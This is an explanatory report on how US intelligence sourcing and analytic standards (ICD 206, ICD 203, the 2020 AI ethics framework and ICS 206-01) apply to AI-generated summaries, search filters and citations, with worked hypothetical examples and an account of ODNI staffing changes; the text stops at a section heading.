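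ODNI is responsible for monitoring compliance and identifying "areas for improvement", but the directive gives it no express power to stop a badly sourced product. ODNI may also have fewer people for this work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, reported that a senior ODNI official had gone on involuntary leave and that staff on loan had apparently returned to their home agencies, as part of a wider effort to shrink the office.

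### Is an AI summary a source?

An AI summary of twenty reports fits the broad definition of a source in ICD 206's glossary. The summary is a discrete parcel of information, and it contributes to the basis of the analysis if an analyst forms a judgment after reading it. A filter fits less well because it affects the evidence without being a parcel of information, although the ranked list it produces might count as one.

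If the summary is a source and a judgment depends on it, the analyst must cite it and supply a descriptor, which could mention the system's error rate or the material it had access to. The agency may also have to preserve the summary, because ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record, for at least a year, of any cited source that changes, disappears or lies outside their normal storage. The directive lists "a chat session transcript" as an example. That phrase fits an exchange with a language model equally well, though ODNI presumably had conversations between people in mind in 2015.

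Calling the summary a source also risks counting the same information twice. If one endnote cites the informant's report and another cites an AI summary that relies on it, the product appears to have two sources for one claim, even though the summary adds no new information. Given the expectation to cite the most original source, the better practice is to cite the underlying reports for the facts and record the system's part separately. Pangea Research reads ODNI's 2024 supplementary standard as treating AI tools themselves as sources that analysts must cite.

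But an analyst who has read only the summary can still cite the underlying reports. A system can attach the right report number to each sentence, and the analyst can copy those numbers into the endnotes. Every citation then leads to an original document, so the product looks better sourced than one that openly cites the summary. Under ICD 206, a citation "shall be generated" whenever a judgment depends on a source, but the directive does not specify who must generate it or require the analyst to have opened the cited report.

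## The US analytic standards, ICD 203, and how compliance is graded

ICD 203 governs the reasoning in an intelligence product, including how analysts present the assumptions behind a judgment, while ICD 206 governs the product's endnotes. The main text of ICD 203 dates from January 2015, and ODNI has amended it twice. One amendment concerned the analytic ombuds, an official who hears complaints about biased or careless analysis. The other made agency heads responsible for training analysts in the standards every year. The directive still doesn't mention AI.

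ICD 203 covers more products than ICD 206 because it applies to "each analytic product" and not only to listed types. An analyst should therefore separate evidence from assumption even in a memo that needs no endnotes.

### The standards and their force

The directive sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. The fifth standard requires it to follow nine "tradecraft standards", which describe what a reader should find in the text.

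| Tradecraft standard | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of each major judgment and explain the doubts |
| 3. Assumptions | Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations |
| 5. Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications |
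| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support it with coherent reasoning |
| 7. Change | Explain whether the judgment differs from earlier analysis |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible, without avoiding hard ones |
| 9. Visuals | Use maps, charts or images where they help |

All products "shall be consistent" with these nine standards, but nearly every instruction within them is a "should". The main exceptions concern wording. Analysts must express likelihood in approved terms, and they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reviewer can prove a breach of either rule from the text alone, but has to argue that an analyst should have stated a missing assumption.

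The wording also favours speed over stating assumptions. Analysis "must" reach customers in time for them to act on it, but analysts only "should" state their assumptions, so an analyst with time for just one of these could cite the text to justify meeting the deadline. However, under the objectivity standard analysts "must" work with awareness of their own assumptions and consider contrary information, although a reviewer cannot easily check an analyst's awareness.

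### Sources, assumptions and alternatives

The first tradecraft standard repeats ICD 206's call for source descriptors and adds that products should identify the "methodologies upon which judgments are based". An AI search or summary is a method in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer has good grounds for asking how a machine selected the evidence.

ICD 203 does not require analysts to assess whether their sources are independent. Its standard on uncertainty lists the "quantity and quality of source material" among the grounds for an analyst's confidence, but includes no warning that copies increase only the quantity. An analyst could therefore cite twenty reprints of one story, in good faith, as grounds for confidence.

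The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Products should "state assumptions explicitly when they serve as the linchpin of an argument" or "bridge key information gaps". They should also "explain the implications for judgments if assumptions prove to be incorrect" and, where appropriate, name indicators, meaning future observations that would change the judgment.

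Analysts can therefore leave routine assumptions unstated, such as the assumption that a satellite image is correctly dated. The 2002 estimate's premise that Iraq had kept its weapons programmes would have met both tests for disclosure, because the main judgments depended on it and it filled a gap in the evidence. However, the directive leaves analysts to identify their own assumptions, and the analysts in 2002 were so sure of this premise that they might not have recognised it as one.

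The standard on alternatives calls for a "systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses", especially when a judgment is uncertain or complex, or when an unlikely event would have serious effects. An analyst who asks what else could explain the evidence may notice an assumption that had been treated as fact.

Evidence for the techniques analysts use to do this is thin. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, cite a review of the twelve techniques in a US tradecraft manual, which found that researchers had studied only six, three had credible studies behind them, and one had worked consistently in experiments. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the views of influential insiders and are only loosely based on decision science. They suggest that some current practices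 may lower the quality of analysis. A paragraph on alternatives shows that the analyst considered them, but is weak evidence that the main judgment improved.

### An assumption made by a search filter

Suppose an analyst must judge whether a port that closed on 3 March is still closed a month later. An AI system searches the month's reporting for mentions of ships unloading there and finds none. The analyst writes that the port is "very likely" still closed.

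The analyst has never seen the setting that makes the system drop any document its translation model scores as unreliable. Most local harbour notices fall below the threshold because they are written in dialect. The engineer who chose the threshold assumed that badly translated documents would add nothing, and the analyst's judgment now depends on that assumption.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst initially thinks the port is equally likely to be open or closed. A complete search would have a 90% chance of finding at least one report of a ship unloading if the port were open, and there would be none to find if it were closed. An empty result then makes the odds of closure 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%, which is "very likely" on ICD 203's scale. If the filter cuts the chance of finding a report from 90% to 30%, the same empty result makes the odds 100 to 70, a probability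 of about 59%, which is only "likely".

An analyst who knew about the setting could follow the directive by writing something like this:

> The port is likely still closed. We have found no report of a ship unloading since 3 March. We assume our search would have found any such report, but it excluded documents that the translation system scored as unreliable, including most local harbour notices. If the assumption is wrong, the lack of reports is weak evidence of closure, and the port may be partly open. A satellite image of a ship unloading at the quay would change our judgment.

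This version discloses the method, separates the evidence from the assumption, and explains what follows if the assumption is wrong. It also names an indicator and raises the possibility that the port is partly open.

Whether the analyst could have known depends on what the software displays. If it shows only the results, the analyst cannot write the clause about translation scores. The analyst could still state the general assumption that the search was able to find relevant reports, since any argument from a lack of reports depends on it. That would be honest, but it would not help the reader judge how safe the assumption was.

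The analyst could learn more by considering the alternative, asking where evidence of an open port would appear and whether the system searches there. That might lead the analyst to call the engineer and learn about the threshold. However, ICD 203 does not require the agency to make the answer available, and it requires analysts to be aware of their "own assumptions", which include an engineer's setting only in a loose sense.

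### Who checks, and with what power

Agency heads must ensure that the products their agencies send out properly apply the standards. ICD 203 does not describe a supervisor's review, but in practice the managers who approve drafts do much of this work before customers see the product. A manager can send back a draft that omits a linchpin assumption, but the directive does not require the manager to look at the search behind the draft or to record that they checked for assumptions.

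Each agency must also run a programme that evaluates its products against the standards, and report on it every year to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. That official oversees the agencies' programmes and runs a separate one for the whole community, choosing subjects or regions to review each year. The community-wide programme reviews hundreds of products after they are finished, so an error it finds has usually already reached a reader.

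The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into poor tradecraft or political bias. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe doing so would not keep the complaint confidential. The directive gives the ombuds no power to withdraw a product or overrule an agency. The ombuds operates independently and may not hold another ODNI post, but reports to the deputy director for mission integration.

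ICD 203 names no sanctions. Evaluation results are used in training, and ODNI selects exemplary products to teach from. An agency could presumably use poor grades in an analyst's appraisal, but it would do so under its own personnel rules. Robert Cardillo, a former senior ODNI official whom Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman quote, wrote that the directive "holds analysts and managers accountable for results", but little in its text supports so strong a claim.

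Outsiders cannot check the results either, because ODNI reports its findings to Congress and the detailed grades stay inside the government. Fingar, who supervised the drafting of the standards, once said that data on thousands of products showed "in aggregate, we're getting better". But Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found no published evidence that would settle whether better tradecraft makes judgments more accurate. They knew that a historian had referred to a handful of studies that seemed to show such a link, but they had no access to the studies. One ombudsman's findings did become public, in Zulauf's *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*, an unclassified report on alleged political bias.

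### Whether graders agree

ODNI's evaluators use a 26-page rating scale that the office has not published. Van Gelder (2019) explains in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that they grade most tradecraft standards from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (3). Two raters assess each product and can agree on a joint grade, and a third checks their work. The evaluators also write comments, which should consider factors such as how long the analysts had.

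*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people using a lightly adapted version of this scale would give the same grades. The researchers recruited 15 raters in Melbourne, all with postgraduate training or study in the humanities and experience of marking essays. After a two-hour training session, each rater graded the same 64 reports over four days, without discussing them. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier analysis because the problems had no earlier analysis to compare the reports with.

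They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The higher the value, the more of the variation in scores reflects differences between the reports rather than who graded them.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

These figures fit a standard formula. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Averaging works because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency, so it requires raters who make different mistakes.

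The result for three raters is encouraging for ODNI, which also uses three, though its raters discuss their grades, whereas the experiment averaged them. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.416 to 0.800. Part of the disagreement came from the standard on visuals. Without it, agreement among three raters rose to 0.759, almost as high as it would have been with six raters and the standard included. Grades from a single supervisor who applies the whole scale to a draft are much less reliable.

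Agreement between individual raters was poor to fair on every separate standard, and their complaints of "box-ticking" help to explain why. A report earned marks for having a feature, however badly it was done. One rater felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Van Gelder, who belonged to the same research project, says that to grade the standard on assumptions well, a rater has to work out what the author assumed, which can be as hard as writing the report. A tired rater may just look for a paragraph labelled "assumptions".

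Raters face the same temptation with the standard on sources, because it grades sources and methods together. If a product described every informant carefully but omitted the search filter, the rater would have to reflect both facts in a single number. Van Gelder did not know whether ODNI adds the grades into a total. If it does, the total could hide a serious fault. A product that scored 0 on assumptions and 3 on the other seven numbered standards would still get 21 points out of 24.

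Earlier experiments suggest that training helps. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had 41 postgraduate students in London grade 27 reports, with three students grading each report. The students had no training beyond half an hour with the scale. A second experiment added basic training, which substantially improved both the agreement between graders and the match with expert scores. With training, the grades were at least fairly reliable and at least moderately correlated with the experts'. But the experts belonged to the team developing the software used to write the reports and had discussed the same problems at length, so their scores were not a very independent benchmark.

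Neither study used working intelligence officers as graders or real intelligence products, and the invented problems contained all the information needed to solve them. The raters could judge how well a report described its evidence, but they had no other records to check whether two sources shared an origin or a filter had removed a third. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that graders would catch those faults. ODNI's evaluators would have the same limitation if they worked from the finished product alone.

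Van Gelder suggests an easier way to grade, in which the rater starts from full marks and looks for specific faults. An experienced reader could quickly find a disqualifying fault without assessing every virtue. In AI-assisted work, the rater could look for judgments that rest on a lack of reports, then ask what the system had excluded.

### Language models as graders

A language model could grade every product before publication, instead of only a sample. The CIA tools that Michael Ellis described in April 2026 would do something similar by comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of how well language models grade products against ICD 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a question posed by an Air Force intelligence staff, treats as open how to verify that a model's own summaries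 meet the standards.

The closest evidence comes from related fields. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) uses language models to grade reports from security operation centres, the teams that monitor computer networks for attacks. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses a language model to judge proposed military actions against expert-written rubrics. To judge proportionality, the model follows a checklist that compares expected military advantage with likely harm to others. *WARBENCH* found that such rubrics worked better than letting the model judge without them. This suggests that a model would grade better with ODNI's detailed scale than with the directive's short paragraphs.

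Detailed rubrics don't remove every weakness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gathers evidence that language models confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance when grading, and that small changes to the input can produce very different grades. Newer models may do better, but confusion between criteria would matter here because an AI-drafted product is usually fluent whether or not its assumptions are sound.

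Machine graders could also agree because they overlook the same problems. Three runs of one model may return almost identical scores for this reason, in which case averaging them would add little and the results for human graders would not apply.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found only one study that rigorously evaluated the quality of AI-written reports. In that study, no model produced acceptable reports on who was behind complex cyberattacks, but models could draft structured text at earlier stages of the work. The review found no study that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

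### The reviewing offices since 2025

The office that runs these checks has had an unsettled two years. Tulsi Gabbard, who was DNI until June 2026, claimed to have cut about 500 staff, or 30% of the office. Intelligencehistory's *Estimating the estimators* reports that the *New York Times* doubted cuts on that scale had taken place. Straight Arrow News' *Trump's new intelligence chief starts purge of agency workforce* put the reduction at roughly 40%.

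Her temporary successor, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 people within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). A source told CBS News that those who left had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). On 28 July, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and said that a fifth, "near final" round of terminations was under way. He did not disclose how many employees that round affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

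Will Ruger's departure bears directly on ICD 203 because he was the deputy director for mission integration, the official who runs the community-wide reviews and to whom the ombuds reports. Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ODNI had placed Ruger on administrative leave, while Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Pulte fired him. ODNI later listed Trent Maul as acting deputy.

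Pulte also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council, by Curlee and Feinberg's count. Those who left the council included senior officers who had overseen analysis on Russia, China and Europe, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Their loss probably weakened supervision before publication more than it affected grading afterwards. Public accounts do not show how many product evaluators remain or whether the annual reviews have continued. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the new DNI, began asking some dismissed employees to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

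The administration presents the changes as a correction. Trump said that ODNI should be smaller and employed many people who "shouldn't be there", meaning holdovers from earlier administrations. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that "mass firings" were under way. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that Cotton has proposed capping ODNI at 650 employees, compared with a historical range of 1,600 to 2,000. It also reports that Democrats agree that some cuts are justified but object to how the administration made them.

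ODNI removed the National Intelligence Council's leaders in May 2025, saying it did so to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence (*Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, 2025). The council had just judged that Venezuela's government had not directed a criminal gang to enter the United States, a finding that undercut the administration's case in court.

Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who worked on the White House staff under both Biden and Trump, argues in *What They Want to Hear* that ICD 203 binds analysts but leaves their leaders free to bury or rewrite the work. She also objects that the ombuds reports up a chain of command that may be the source of pressure on analysts. Unpublished results from a CIA ombudsman's survey lend her some support. According to Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, people familiar with the results told *The Atlantic*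 that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly. However, the survey was voluntary, and the number of respondents is unknown.

Curlee accepts part of the administration's case. A review by CIA director John Ratcliffe found that a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference was written on a compressed timetable and included a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. She regards these as real problems, but notes that the Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan inquiry had endorsed the assessment, and she condemns the reprisals against its authors.

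Both sides appeal to the same standards, which can be interpreted broadly. The CIA, for example, retracted 19 finished products, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, because Ratcliffe said they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee says Ratcliffe offered no evidence. ICD 203 requires agency heads to ensure that products apply the standards, and withdrawing a bad product is a reasonable way to do that. But the directive does not require them to publish a grade, consult the ombuds or explain the decision. Curlee wants Congress to require that a written rationale for any recall or substantive revision be sent to the intelligence committees, along with any dissents.

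## The 2020 AI ethics principles and framework for US intelligence

ODNI issued the 2015 texts of ICD 203 and ICD 206 before language models could draft a report, and neither has rules for choosing or testing an AI system. On 23 July 2020, it released two documents on that subject, a set of AI ethics principles and a longer framework. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, had recently approved both. The agencies' data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and other staff developed the framework together.

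The shorter document is the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. It commits the agencies to obey the law, be transparent and accountable, be objective and equitable, temper machine suggestions with human judgment, keep systems secure, and draw on outside science. The Principles call themselves "general norms" for applying existing law and policy, which they do not change. They do not address the sources behind an assessment.

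The longer document, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), is a guide for people who buy, design, build, use or manage AI. It consists mostly of questions, in 57 bulleted items under ten headings. According to its introduction, the guide is "not a checklist" and parts of it may not apply in every case. Neither document created enforceable duties by itself, but ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later required agencies to follow both.

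Some US government pages now say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of a September 2026 executive order, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order changed the wording but not the legal definition. The 2020 principles and framework may therefore appear as the "Principles of SI Ethics" and the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework", the names used on the U.S. Intelligence Community's website.

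### What the questions are about

Six of the Framework's headings bear on source checking. The questions below are paraphrases.

| Heading | Typical question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and accountability | At what point should a person step in, and who is accountable? | The system's output |
| Undesired bias | Are the data complete, and do they represent the subject? | The system's data, which may include an analyst's sources |
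| Testing | How accurate must the system be, and what did an outside developer assume? | The system |
| Documentation | Where did the data come from, and what is the system for? | The system's data and purpose |
| Explainability | What would you tell a customer who asks how you know this? | The output, and possibly the sources behind it |
| Periodic review | Do the training data still resemble the conditions in which the system works? | The system's data |

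"Data" here can mean the data developers use to train a model, the separate data they use to test it, or the operational data the system processes in use. For a tool that summarises reports, the operational data are the analyst's sources, so a question about whether the data are complete can cover them. But an official answers that question for the tool as a whole. The answer may establish that the tool uses a good range of newspapers, but it cannot show whether the three articles behind a particular judgment came from one press release.

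The Framework's section on human judgment has users decide, depending on the risk, at what points, "if any", a person must take part in the decision process. One point it suggests is before anyone uses the results in analysis, which is also the right time to check sources. However, the accountable person needs to know only enough to judge the AI's reliability and accuracy. A more perceptive question in the section is how adding an accountable person might introduce confirmation bias. The CIA had that problem in December 2002, when the analyst who defended Curveball's reporting was also the one whose judgments relied on it.

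The framework mentions assumptions twice. The section on bias quotes ICD 203's requirement that analysts work with awareness of their own assumptions, but doesn't instruct them to write those assumptions down. The section on testing has users consider the risks in an outside developer's assumptions, and what they will be unable to learn if the developer calls its methods proprietary. Considering those risks could have uncovered a setting like the translation threshold in the port example. But this provision applies only "if a third party created the AI", and the engineer in that example could just as well have worked for the agency.

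The Framework also accepts that filters are biased by design. Agencies build systems to screen out irrelevant information, concentrate on particular targets and limit the use of information about Americans, so only "undesired" bias needs correcting. This is reasonable, since an unfiltered feed would be useless, but an agency could easily classify a filter as intended and never look at what it removes.

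The framework's section on explainability includes the question "How were the results independently verified?" This probably means that someone other than the developer, or some method other than the model, should confirm that the output is correct. It could instead mean that a second source should confirm what the system reported, but the question comes just after one about accuracy and performance metrics, and "independently" describes the checking, not the sources. A reviewer who compared a summary with the articles it summarised could answer the question fully and still not know whether the articles had a common origin.

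The Framework is stronger on provenance. It has users record where data and outputs came from, in enough detail for an auditor to tell which version of a model drew on which data. A reviewer could use this record to trace a summary back to its articles, which is the first step in looking for copies. The Framework does not include the next step, finding out where each article got its information. It also does not call for a person to check that sources are independent or varied, or to state the assumptions behind a judgment. The word "diverse" appears once, in a question about the team's range of perspectives.

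### Bias against people and one-sided sourcing

The Framework uses "bias" for two faults that need different checks. One is treating a group of people worse than others, for instance by mistaking harmless remarks for threats more often when the speaker uses a certain dialect. Testers find this by comparing error rates between groups. The other is one-sided sourcing, where too much of the evidence has the same origin or point of view. This can happen even if the system treats everyone alike, so someone has to trace where the evidence came from.

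A tool can be equally accurate across groups and still give an analyst a one-sided account. Suppose it summarises 900 articles in a country's majority language and 100 in a minority language, and is 95% accurate on both. A tester comparing error rates would find no difference between the groups. But if all 1,000 articles repeat the government's figures for an election, the analyst sees only the government's figures.

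The two faults can also have the same cause. In the port example, the translation threshold served speakers of the dialect badly and kept their notices out of the evidence. Comparing error rates by language would reveal this, so work on fairness sometimes also improves sourcing.

The Framework's definition of undesired bias covers both faults. It defines such bias as bias that could "undermine analytic validity and reliability, harm individuals, or impact civil liberties", and one-sided sourcing undermines validity. AFCEA, an association of military communications and intelligence professionals, observed that bias gets more attention than any other subject in the document, with three paragraphs and six sets of questions. But those questions deal with discrimination, error margins, training data and the make-up of the team. An agency could answer all of them carefully without checking who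 owns the newspapers among its sources. ICD 505 later treated the two kinds of bias separately, prohibiting unlawful discriminatory bias and leaving analytic bias to ICD 203.

### A tool that summarises foreign news

In this hypothetical example, an agency buys a system that reads foreign news sites every night, translates the articles, groups them by event and writes a paragraph on each group. The official responsible for the system works through the Framework before analysts start using it.

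The official first writes down that the tool is for keeping up with events and that nobody should base a judgment on a summary alone. In answering the question about completeness, the official finds that the list of sites for one country contains only three newspapers, all from the capital, and adds eleven regional outlets. Staff then compare 200 summaries with the original articles and find 192 (96%) faithful, with similar results in every language. The developer explains which articles the system discards. The official has each summary marked as AI-generated, keeps a record of model versions, schedules a review every three months and names a person who can switch the tool off.

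All of this is worth doing, and most of it answers questions that ICD 203 and ICD 206 leave out. Then one morning the tool produces this summary:

> Thirteen outlets report that fuel has run out across the province. One local radio station describes partial supplies.

The summary is accurate, but all thirteen outlets took the story from the state news agency. The radio station sent a reporter, who found half the filling stations open. The reports therefore come from two origins that disagree, and only the radio report is known to rest on first-hand observation. An analyst who sees thirteen reports against one will probably write that the province has run out of fuel.

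The analyst saw the radio station's report only because the official had diligently added regional outlets. But ten of the other outlets the official added were papers that reprint the agency's stories, so the number of sources supporting the false claim rose from three to thirteen. The accuracy test could not reveal this problem because it measured whether summaries matched their articles, and this summary did.

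The analyst's judgment also depends on the assumption that the state agency had no reason to exaggerate. If the government was preparing to ration fuel and wanted an excuse, the agency did have a reason. The official who approved the tool could not have foreseen this assumption, because it is part of this particular judgment and not of the software.

The Framework question most likely to catch the error is the one about a customer who asks, "How do you know this?" C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) quotes Ben Huebner, ODNI's civil liberties protection officer, telling reporters at the launch that a briefer could never reply that this was "kind of what the algorithm is telling us". An analyst who prepared for the question by opening the articles would notice the agency's name on some of them. But "thirteen outlets reported it,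 and the tool is 96% accurate" also sounds like a good answer, and an analyst in a hurry would have it ready without opening any of the articles. A question about how many separate origins an output relies on, and whether the tool displays them, would have been much harder to answer that way.

### Guidance by questions

The main argument for writing the Framework as questions is that no single set of rules could fit everything the agencies do with AI. The Framework covers uses from basic office tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and a program that sorts invoices doesn't need the same human review as one that identifies suspects. Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI innovation hub, told reporters it was "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts" while the technology was changing so fast. Later events support him, since detailed rules written in mid-2020 would have suited image recognition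 and speech-to-text better than the drafting tools that arrived afterwards, while the question of how you know something applies to all of them.

Questions can also prompt more thought than a list of required features. The raters who tried ODNI's scale for ICD 203 complained of box-ticking, which is harder to do when answering a question about what a developer assumed.

The Framework's weakness is that it sets no deadline for answering its questions, imposes no penalty for skipping them, and names no office that must receive the answers. A user can also decide that a question doesn't apply. When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies were following the guidance, Huebner pointed to the documentation, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could examine. That is sensible where the documentation exists, but people who skip the questions will also leave the thinnest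 records, so these officials will have little to examine in the cases that most need review.

An agency can fill part of this gap itself. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that the FBI had published an AI policy, set up an AI Ethics Council and inventoried its uses of AI. Such a council could refuse to approve a tool until someone had answered the questions, but it would be reviewing the tool, not each report written with its help.

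Firmer duties would not guarantee compliance either. The Treasury's inspector general examined how the department's intelligence office had carried out the AI provisions of the 2023 defence authorisation act (Treasury OIG, 2025). Of the seven provisions for which the office had primary responsibility, it had implemented three, two of them late. It had not implemented the other four, in three cases because the DNI had not issued the necessary guidelines. Still, the auditors could identify the unmet requirements because the law set out who had to do what. An auditor would struggle to show that leaving one of the Framework's questions unanswered was a breach.

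The Defense Department adopted its own AI ethics principles in February 2020, and in 2022 it turned them into 64 lines of effort assigned to particular offices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that staffing problems and poor collaboration still hampered the work. It recommended that the department define roles in the forum meant to resolve such issues. Assigning the tasks did not ensure that the department completed them, but it allowed GAO to measure progress.

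For source checking, the subject of the Framework's questions matters more than the lack of enforcement. Even if every agency had answered every question in full, analysts would have had better tools and better records of how those tools worked, but the fuel report would still have reached them as thirteen outlets against one. The Framework has users consider whether someone has authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI", but stopping the tool does not stop an assessment that an analyst has already written from its output from going out. If an official switched the tool off an hour before a deadline, the analyst would still have the same draft and no quick way to find the original articles.

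## The 2024 standard for citing open sources and AI tools

ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01 on 2 December 2024. The standard explains how to apply ICD 206 to material from outside the classified collection system, including the output of AI tools. It includes instructions for the endnote analysts write after using an AI tool. The 2020 Framework dealt with an AI tool as a whole and had no such instructions. ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network, and did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research.

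ODNI's *ICD 101* sets out the types of policy document. It ranks standards below directives and requires standards to be consistent with them, so ICS 206-01 can add detail to ICD 206 but cannot override it.

### Public, commercial and open-source material

The standard distinguishes publicly and commercially available information from the intelligence that analysts produce with it. Publicly available information is anything published or broadcast for the public, available to people online, on request, by subscription or by purchase, or that a casual observer could see or hear. Commercially available information is data of a kind that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to other private buyers. It also includes data that companies knowingly and voluntarily supply only to governments.

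Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. In Pangea Research's example, a news article is public information, a satellite image from a private company is commercial information, and an assessment of troop movements that draws on both is OSINT.

The guide argues that the first two categories, public and commercial information, tell readers how easily they can check a source. Anyone can open a public court filing, but a reader may have to buy access to a company's database. However, public information includes things people buy, so a newspaper's paid archive seems to fit both categories. An item's category also depends on how the analyst obtained it. A free social media post is public information, but the same post inside a company's paid feed is commercial information,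 so a product that cites both versions appears to draw on two kinds of source.

### Which products need full sourcing

Published accounts differ on the standard's scope. MeriTalk lists all-source products, products that combine several collection disciplines, and stand-alone open-source products, whether analytic or not. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the data company Babel Street, Mason writes that the standard covers every intelligence product, including databases and graphics, and that every citation must have a source descriptor. Pangea Research instead describes three levels.

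| Type of work | Example | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source assessment | A judgment about troop movements | Citations with descriptors of each source's quality |
| Curated open-source report | A daily media summary | The name of each source, with less about its quality |
| Internal holdings | A research database | Good metadata, but no formal citations |

Pangea Research's version fits ICD 206 better, since that directive applies only to listed types of product and a subordinate standard could hardly extend it to every database. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the new text settled an old doubt about scope and applies to both open-source reporting and all-source analysis across the whole community. His claim is about which agencies and disciplines the standard covers, so it is compatible with lighter rules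 for lighter products.

The middle level matters for AI because automated summaries of foreign news resemble a daily media summary. A summary from the hypothetical tool that reported a fuel shortage would have to name the thirteen outlets it drew on but could include little information about them. Full sourcing would be required only when an analyst used the summary in an assessment, and that analyst might not have read any of the articles.

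### Citing an AI tool

The standard defines AI broadly, covering both programs that recognise vehicles in satellite images and chatbots that draft text. Analysts have to cite these tools in enough detail for a reader to judge what each one contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, an online guide for practitioners, lists the tool's name, its performance, the origin of its training data, the model version and the relevant parameters. For generative AI, Pangea Research adds the prompt and any standing instructions to the system. For computer vision, which identifies objects in images, it adds the confidence threshold, the score below which the analyst ignores a match.

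Zubic gives precision and recall as examples of performance measures. Precision is the share of a tool's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. Suppose a set of images contains 150 fuel tankers, and a model flags 100 vehicles as tankers, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 60%. An analyst relies on precision when reporting that tankers are present and on recall when reporting that there are no others.

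With a recall figure for harbour notices, the analyst in the earlier port example would have known that an empty search result meant little. But developers usually report average recall over their test data, and a tool that finds 90% of documents overall may find only 30% of those in a local dialect.

The citation should include the prompt because the prompt can contain an assumption. An analyst who types "Summarise the reports on why the port closed" has told the model that the port closed, and a reader who sees the prompt can allow for that. Mason reproduces the standard's example, in which a user asks an imaginary platform called TalkXYZ for a formal report on Beijing and its history. The prompt ends with "Include citations from National Geographic." Readers can tell from this that the answer will rely on one magazine, but not which articles the model used or whether its citations are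 real.

An analyst might cite the invented fuel summary like this:

> 7\. Agency B, NewsDigest, machine-written summary, "Fuel supply in the province", 6 May 2026, 05:40 GMT. Unclassified. Model: ExampleLM, version 4.1. Prompt: "Summarise today's reports on the fuel shortage in under 50 words." Training data: the developer does not disclose their origin. Performance: 192 of 200 test summaries matched the original articles. Saved copy: record 88213.
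>
> Descriptor: The tool summarised machine translations of 14 articles, which are saved with the record. Nobody has compared this summary with the articles. The summary counts outlets, several of which may have taken the story from one origin.

Software could fill in most of the first paragraph automatically. An attentive reader might notice that the prompt assumes the shortage exists. The descriptor is more useful for weighing the claim, but an analyst has to know the information in it and choose to write it down. Even without the descriptor's warning about origins, the endnote would give the technical details that Zubic and Pangea Research list.

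### The provenance rule

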